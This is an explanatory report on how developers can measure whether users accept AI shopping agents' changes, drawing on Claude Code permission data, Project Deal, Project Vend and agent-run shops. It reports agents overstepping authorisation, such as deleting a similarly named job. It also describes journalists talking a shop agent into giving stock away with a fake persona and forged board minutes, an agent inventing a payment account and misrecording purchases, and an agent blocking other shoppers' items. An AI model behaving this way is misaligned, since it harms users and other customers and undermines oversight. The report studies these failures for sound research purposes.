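It's unclear how far the grocery result applies to agents. Shop staff chose these substitutes, whereas a shopping agent is supposed to act for the customer. People might forgive the agent's choice more easily for that reason, or feel more let down by it. The averages also combine good substitutes with bad ones. Amorim recommends choosing substitutes based on a customer's past purchases, and Hoang and Breugelmans reached a similar conclusion from their pretend grocery orders.

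### Users approve nearly every prompt

Most of what companies have published about people supervising agents concerns programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity Anthropic studied on its public interface in early 2026, and e-commerce made up no more than a few percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

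Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. Users rejected the agent's plans for upcoming work much more often, 39% of the time.

A 97% approval rate could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible, or that users have stopped reading the proposals. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to orders and 100 of them are unwanted. Users who read carefully approve the other 900, for an approval rate of 90%. Users who notice only 14 of the unwanted changes approve 986, for a rate of 98.6%, so they look more satisfied even though they approved 86 changes they did not want.

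To measure how closely people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through six that testers had refused.

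The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they probably took less care than a developer working on a real project, and 13.6% is a doubtful estimate for live users. The decline over a session is more likely to occur among live users too, since long strings of prompts are tedious for anyone. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case some of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

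Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans would use auto mode by default, so the automated check, rather than the user, would review most actions. Evidence that users are poor at reviewing prompts supports that decision. The company gives the counts and the main features of the design, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to put down to chance. But the test used clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show that software judges matters of taste better than a user does, such as whether one television is an acceptable replacement for another.

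### Which questions get a real answer

Anthropic suggests that users look more closely at plans than at permission prompts. This is plausible, but users may also have more reason to reject plans. A plan involves many choices on which people can reasonably disagree, and rejecting one before work starts wastes little effort. A user who rejects a plan may want only a small correction.

Either explanation gives the developer of a shopping agent a reason to have it ask about the purchase decision rather than each step. A question such as "The set you chose has sold out. Shall I buy this one for $620?" resembles a plan. Separate requests to open the product page, add the set to the cart and enter the address resemble permission prompts, and the user may approve the important one without reading it. The simulated user in *iPrefBench* accepted any number of questions, but a person might start agreeing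 to anything. These are hypotheses to test with shoppers, because the evidence comes from programmers.

An agent that asks for approval less often relies more on earlier consent, which is easy to interpret too broadly. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent found no exact match, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job might have belonged to someone else.

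The automated check makes related mistakes. The version Anthropic described in March missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. A shopping agent could make the same error if it treated approval to spend $5 more on a cable as permission to spend $40 more on a television.

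### Experience with the agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how much they had used the tool. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people start by approving each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, but as they gain experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

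If that is right, users who approve actions automatically may still care what the agent does, and fewer refusals at the prompt don't mean that users object to less. A developer has to count interruptions too, although not all of them are objections. In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone.

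Supervising an agent by interrupting it works better for programming than for shopping. A programmer can often stop the agent halfway through and undo what it has done. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a shopper who looks away for that long may find that the agent has already ordered the $620 television, which the shopper then has to cancel or return.

### Offers and users missing from the records

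Live records contain users' decisions only about the changes they were offered. If an agent gives up whenever a television sells out, its records contain no decisions about substitutes. If it offers only models under $600 and users approve 95% of them, that rate doesn't show how they would respond to one at $620. An agent that learns from past approvals makes this worse because it stops offering what users once refused, so its records can't show whether they have changed their minds.

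Refusals are also easier to lose than approvals. Under AP2, a user who signs for the $620 television leaves two mandates, and the completed purchase adds a receipt for each. A user who closes the same screen without signing leaves only an unfinished checkout. Unless the developer logs the refusal separately, it looks the same as a lost connection or a user who was interrupted.

Anthropic's 97% figure has a similar limit. It covers only the prompts that appeared, so it can't show what users would have refused when no prompt appeared. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

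Users who leave drop out of the records, which could distort Anthropic's comparison of users by experience. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them always approve automatically while 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 later leave, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically, so the rate rises from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic's users may well have come to trust the agent, but the rise in automatic approval could come partly from the departure of those who didn't. Following the same people from their first session would help separate the two explanations.

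This problem also arises in the grocery study, in another form. The delay before a customer's next order can be measured only if the customer orders again. When the records end, a customer who will never return looks the same as one who is on a long holiday. Statistical methods can partly allow for these unfinished waits, but they need assumptions about how many of those customers will return.

### What would have happened otherwise

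To learn whether asking at checkout reduces returns, a developer needs to compare two outcomes for the same order. Let Y₁ be 1 if the user would return the television after the agent asked, and 0 otherwise. Let Y₀ be the same for a purchase without asking. The effect of asking on that order is

Y₁ − Y₀

For any one order, the agent either asked or didn't, so the record contains only one of the two outcomes. The developer has to estimate the missing one from other orders, which may differ in more than whether the agent asked.

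Suppose an agent usually asks when a substitute costs much more and usually doesn't when the difference is small. An invented set of records might look like this:

| | Agent asked | Agent did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Small price difference | 2 of 100 returned (2%) | 36 of 900 returned (4%) |
| Large price difference | 108 of 900 returned (12%) | 24 of 100 returned (24%) |
| All orders | 110 of 1,000 returned (11%) | 60 of 1,000 returned (6%) |

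Within each price group, users returned half as many televisions when the agent asked. Across all orders they returned almost twice as many, but that figure is misleading because the agent asked mostly about the substitutes that users were most likely to return.

The developer can correct for price because the records include it, but they may not include everything else that influenced the agent. If the agent tends to ask when a user sounds fussy, and fussy users return more purchases, the comparison within each price group will make asking look less useful than it is.

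Anthropic's live data have the same problem. The company examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves at the time, so those who picked auto mode may have had different projects or given clearer instructions. Looking only at flagged sessions could also affect the comparison. Anthropic's experiment with the testers does not have this weakness, because people and software judged the same commands, but no real project was at risk.

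For shopping, a developer can avoid both problems by randomising whether the agent asks in real orders. Without such a trial, the developer can still use changes that happened for unrelated reasons. If a software fault stopped the agent from asking for one afternoon, that afternoon's orders would show roughly what happens when it doesn't ask, provided the shoppers and stock were otherwise similar.

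## Field experiments with real goods, money and customers

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings for real money. The experiment recorded both the trades and people's verdicts on what their agents had bought, but it did not compare asking with not asking.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that ran for one week among 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's instructions. Everyone had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person had earned and minus what they had spent.

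The agents traded on Slack. Software selected them in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. In one negotiation, the seller's agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. No agent asked its user for approval, and users could not step in. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way.

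Four copies of the market ran at once, with the same people and the same goods.

| Market | Agents | Visible to employees during trading | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Employees then saw their results in all four markets and rated them in a survey. They learned that market A was the real one only after the survey, and then met to hand over the goods.

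### What the ratings can show

People with the weaker model got worse prices. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold the folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

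Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even-handed deal and either extreme meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, even though the survey included the results of all four markets.

That conclusion may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the two averages suggest. An average near 4 can come from deals that all seemed balanced, or from a mix of deals that seemed unfair to one side or the other. Employees also ranked their four sets of results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus's for the difference to be statistically significant. The true share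 preferring Opus's results could be from about 41% to 78%, which means many people may have noticed the difference even though the study was too small to confirm it.

Still, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent got good terms. The user who wanted a television might be happy with the $620 set because the agent never mentioned a suitable one at $590. A study of user acceptance therefore has to record what else was available, as well as what the user thought of the purchase.

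Employees took the survey before they knew which market was real, so they had no reason to talk themselves into liking the one they were stuck with. However, their answers didn't affect which deals went ahead, so a careless answer had no consequences for them. Eight of the 69 never started the survey and another nine didn't finish it. Forty-six percent said they would pay for an agent like this, but that is a stated intention from volunteers who work for the company that makes the agent.

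### Satisfaction with a deal and acceptance of a change

Project Deal contains only the first of the four senses of acceptance. Employees authorised their agents in advance, in broad terms, and nobody approved a deal when it was made. People had agreed before trading began to hand over their goods, so the handover is a poor sign that they still liked the deal. No deal changed after the agents had settled it. The organisers could have introduced such changes by withdrawing some items at random. For example, if the folding bike had become unavailable before the exchange and the agent had proposed a different bike for $75, the buyer's answer would have measured acceptance.

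In the closest thing to an unwanted purchase, one employee's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic concedes that a person probably wouldn't have bought it twice. Yet nothing in the record of the deal looks wrong, because the agent had found something he liked at a price both agents accepted.

A sandbox could have produced that snowboard purchase, but the grader would have passed it unless somebody had thought to list the employee's possessions. The employee could see the mistake just by looking at the board. A sandbox did reveal the price gap, since only markets B and C had Haiku agents and no goods changed hands in either. Project Deal needed real people to supply preferences and belongings, but it could have compared the two models without anyone exchanging goods.

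### Shops run by agents

In Anthropic's other field experiment, an agent ran a real shop. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, had already built Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the shop's first month, in early 2025, when a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius sold goods from a small fridge and some baskets in the San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers and their payments were real, but the agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

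The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to people who pestered it, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

Anthropic's second-phase report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much more successful business. The agent now ran on newer models, with better tools and a second agent as its manager, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a rule that the agent must look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both more realistic. The manager was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds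 tripled and store credits doubled, so a tester who counted only discounts would have thought the agent's excessive generosity was nearly fixed.

According to Anthropic, results improved partly because the employees who bought from the agent had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. This makes it hard to tell how much the agent itself improved between the two phases, so Anthropic looked for people who were not yet bored with it.

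The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks with both versions of the shop in the paper's newsroom. While only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, the first version firmly refused to stock a PlayStation 5 or cigarettes. Then the newspaper opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved purchases of a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

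The second version, with the manager, held out for a while. A journalist then produced forged board minutes purporting to show that the manager's authority had been suspended. The agent told its manager that the minutes appeared to be fake, and the manager asked for proof. After the two agents discussed the minutes, the manager accepted them, and everything was free again. Like Mythos 5 in the cybersecurity test, the agents recognised a problem and went ahead anyway.

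Much of this would appear in a sandbox. An invented payment account or a sale below cost shows up in the records of any run, whether or not the customer is real. Thinking of the right customer to simulate is harder. A test with one simulated buyer per run would have resembled the newsroom's first few days, when the agent kept to its rules, and few testers would have written a buyer who argues about the Soviet Union for 140 messages. After the journalists had found these tricks, any developer could script them and try them on every new model.

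Later trials followed this pattern. In 2026, about 25 staff at *Fortune* magazine tried to break a newer Andon Labs agent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A sandbox can easily send an agent dozens of requests at once, but testers have to know that this matters.

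Andon Labs has gone on to larger businesses. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had seven vending machines in offices. Its San Francisco shop has human attendants, but an agent handles the hiring, stock and prices (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes the café that came next, where the agent bought 120 eggs although there was no stove. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones as a substitute in the fresh sandwiches. A rule that checked only whether the café had tomatoes would have marked that order as a success.

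These shops show how agents behave under pressure, but much less about whether people accept what agents do. Their customers bought from the agent, whereas a shopping agent buys on its user's behalf. The journalists had every reason to welcome the price of a PlayStation dropping to zero. Anthropic also doesn't report how many customers dropped an order once quotes and waiting times went up, which would have been a useful measure.

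### Goods held in a cart for hours

In October 2026, Mia Sato of The Verge showed that an agent can affect shoppers who have never used one. The RealReal sells second-hand luxury goods, mostly one of a kind, and reserves an item for 20 minutes when somebody puts it in a cart. Sato had Meta's Muse agent put the ten newest listings from one brand in her cart and add them again each time the reservations ran out. Other shoppers could not buy the items for hours, except during short gaps, and Sato bought none of them.

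Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) stresses that Muse was following instructions, and that nobody has shown that another customer lost a purchase. The accounts differ on how much Sato had to do. Radar Digital describes an instruction to repeat the operation whenever the holds expired, while in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026) she repeats the request herself. Radar Digital's version would be more troubling, because one sentence from a user could then block ten items for a day.

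A sandbox with a cart timer would have shown Muse renewing the holds. Most such sandboxes would also have reported no problem, since the agent did what the user asked and spent nothing. The holds keep other customers from buying the handbag, but a sandbox usually has only one customer. A developer could add simulated shoppers who want the same handbag and count how often they find it reserved. The developer would need the shop's own records to find out how many real shoppers would wait and how many would give up.

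The test had consequences that a sandbox test could not have had. The RealReal said it would make it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out, according to *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). Amazon has blocked Muse altogether, and Kohl's does not let agents complete purchases. Live studies of shopping agents can therefore cover only the shops that admit them.

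### A trial that would measure acceptance

To learn which changes users accept, a developer can randomise how the agent handles them. Suppose the $580 television has sold out and the agent has found a similar one for $590, within the user's $600 limit. The trial has three groups.

| Group | What the agent does | What the user can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Describes the change and waits | Approve, refuse or not answer |
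| Substitute and disclose | Buys the $590 set and reports the change at once | Keep it, cancel or return it |
| Cancel | Stops, and explains why | Order the $590 set, buy something else or do nothing |

None of the groups receives silent substitutions, because users can't accept a change they don't know about. The trial also leaves the $620 set out of the second group, because the developer already knows that buying it would break the user's limit. The agent can still ask users about it, so the trial can measure how many approve a price above their stated limit.

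Software should assign each user to a group at random and keep them there. If the same person were asked about one order and not about the next, a drop in their later orders could result from being asked or from not being asked. The comparison should start from each user's first change, because until then the agent treats all three groups alike.

The choice of outcome needs more care than the randomisation. Return rates by themselves would be misleading, because in the first group the users most likely to return the set have already refused it. Take an invented result with 1,000 changes in each of two groups:

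| | Ask | Substitute and disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions bought | 700 | 1,000 |
| Televisions returned | 35 (5% of those bought) | 250 (25% of those bought) |
| Televisions kept | 665 | 750 |

Asking led to far fewer returns, but users kept 85 more sets when the agent substituted. Which approach is better depends on why they kept those extra sets. Some users may be glad that the agent went ahead, perhaps because they would have missed its question and lost the last set. Others may have kept a television they didn't want because returning it was too much trouble.

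The developer can reduce this ambiguity by collecting returns free of charge in every group, so that keeping the set is closer to a real choice. It should also ask every user the same short question a month later, and compare all the users whose orders changed, including those who refused or never answered. It can check both the returns and the answers against later orders, as in the grocery study, where customers who had received a substitute took longer to come back.

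The groups can also interfere with each other. If the agent holds the last television in a cart while it waits for an answer, a user in another group may find it sold out. Shoppers at The RealReal might have had the same problem. The trial should record these holds and limit how long they last. Where stock is very short, randomising by shop or by day may be better than randomising by user.

### How many orders the trial needs

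Suppose that 80% of users accept the change in one group and 75% in another, on whichever outcome the developer has chosen beforehand. The usual formula for the number of changes needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means that a trial of two equally good methods would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that a trial would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With the numbers put in,

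n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

Two groups need about 2,180 changes. If 12% of orders contain a change, as in the earlier invented example, the developer has to run about 18,000 orders (2,180 / 0.12). This assumes each change comes from a different user, since several changes from one person carry less information than the same number from different people.

The size of the difference matters most, because the formula divides by its square.

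| Acceptance rates | Changes per group | Orders for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 4,800 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 18,000 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 108,000 |

If only 4.8% of live orders contain a change, as reweighting estimated for a shop with few stock-outs, the figure in the middle row rises to about 45,000 orders. Comparing all three groups with one another also takes more data, because three comparisons are more likely than one to produce a false result by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the requirement to about 1,450 changes per group, or 36,000 orders in all.

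Effects on later orders are harder to detect, especially if the analysis includes users whose orders didn't change. Suppose 50% of users order again within a month if the agent handles the change well, and 45% if it doesn't. A trial that compares only users whose order changed needs about 26,000 orders in total. Comparing all users takes about 218,000, because the 88% of orders without a change dilute the difference from 5 percentage points to 0.6.

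A large company could collect samples of this size, but a small one could not. According to Yildirim, Meta's chief executive said in October that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents. A small developer could still distinguish an 80% acceptance rate from a 50% one, which takes fewer than 40 changes per group. It could not learn much about televisions and groceries separately, because 1,090 changes per group are enough for only one overall comparison, and each kind of change needs a separate comparison.

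### Novelty and repetition

People treat a new agent differently from one they are used to. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to fool the shopkeeper, then lost interest. Users of a shopping agent may read every message carefully at first and later approve whatever appears, as testers of Claude Code tended to do over a single session. They might also accept a poor substitute product when the service is new but lose patience by the fifth one.

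A two-week trial would mostly measure how users respond to their first substitution. Suppose 90% of users accept their first substitution but only 70% accept their fifth. The trial would show an acceptance rate close to 90%, and the developer would discover the decline only a few months later. To detect it, the trial has to follow the same users through several substitutions and measure acceptance separately for the first, second and later ones. This is easier with groceries than with televisions, because few people buy more than one television a year.

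Randomisation helps because the agent is equally new to every group, but the novelty can still wear off at different rates. Customers may tire of an agent's questions after ten orders, for example, but grow to like reliable substitutions more.

### Releasing the agent in stages

After the sandbox, developers should first let the agent follow live orders without acting on them, before they try anything on the scale of 18,000 orders. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, gives large companies similar advice, which is to run an AI-operated "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. For a shopping agent, this would show how often real orders run into a change and what the agent would do about it, but not whether users would accept its proposals, because they would never see them.

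The agent can then buy for a few users, asking about every change, under a low spending limit. In the newsroom shop, a person approved each purchase by the first version, while the second could spend up to $80 on an order by itself. The randomised trial comes next, followed by a wider release. Before each stage, the developer should decide what would halt the expansion. The 3/n rule gives the number of clean orders to require before moving on.

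Good results in an early stage may not hold when more people use the agent. In The Wall Street Journal's office, an agent behaved well with a handful of colleagues but gave its stock away when it dealt with 70. The first users of a shopping agent are also likely to be enthusiasts, like the volunteers in Project Deal. Each stage should therefore have its own randomised comparison. A developer who only compares the second stage with the first can't tell whether a difference comes from the agent or its users.

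### Consent and reversibility

Users in the second group will receive things they did not choose, so they must agree beforehand. To ask fairly, the company would explain that the agent may replace sold-out goods within limits the user sets, that it is comparing several ways of handling this, and that the user can leave at any time. If a user refused, the agent would ask them about every change. The trial's results then apply to people willing to let an agent choose for them, and in the FCA's survey most people were not. Users who know that substitutions are being studied may also check their orders more closely than usual.

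Project Deal shows one way to hide part of an experiment from participants without harming them. Its volunteers knew that agents would trade for them without asking for approval, but not that some of them would be represented by a weaker model in two of the markets. They lost nothing as a result, because Anthropic had made only the deals in an all-Opus market binding. A live shopping trial has only one version of each order, so anything it hides affects a real purchase.

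Which changes enter the trial should depend on how easily a user can undo them. The newsroom, for example, returned its PlayStation but still has the fish. Muse asks for approval before it completes a purchase, and its payments come with fee-free returns, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*. With that protection, a user whose agent chooses the wrong television mainly loses time. For non-refundable flights and fresh food, the agent should ask the user first.

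A refund does not make up for every loss. While the $590 set is on its way, a better one may sell out, and the user may have wanted a television for Saturday's match. Users in the cancel group bear that risk too, because they get no television unless they act. One compromise is to place the order but delay dispatch for two hours, so that the user can stop it with one tap. People will also accept more substitutes when returns are free, so the trial's result would overstate acceptance in a shop that charges for them.

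### Legal conditions for live testing

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, largely exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets out how developers may test "high-risk" systems on real people before release. They must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, register the test, and normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by up to another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

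Article 60 does not normally cover shopping agents. It applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and credit scoring. An agent that also assessed whether a user could afford to pay in instalments might be covered, because the annex includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm still applies to an ordinary shopping agent, as does EU consumer law, which gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. Even where Article 60 doesn't apply, its conditions on consent, withdrawal and reversal would make a good protocol for the trial described above.

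In 2025, the UK's FCA launched AI Live Testing, a voluntary programme in which it supports selected firms as they try out AI in financial services with real customers. An agent that compares televisions and fills a cart falls outside the programme, because retail shopping is not a financial service. A bank that wanted its own agent to pay for customers' shopping would be a better fit. A developer whose agent starts payments directly from users' bank accounts may need FCA authorisation whether or not it joins the programme.
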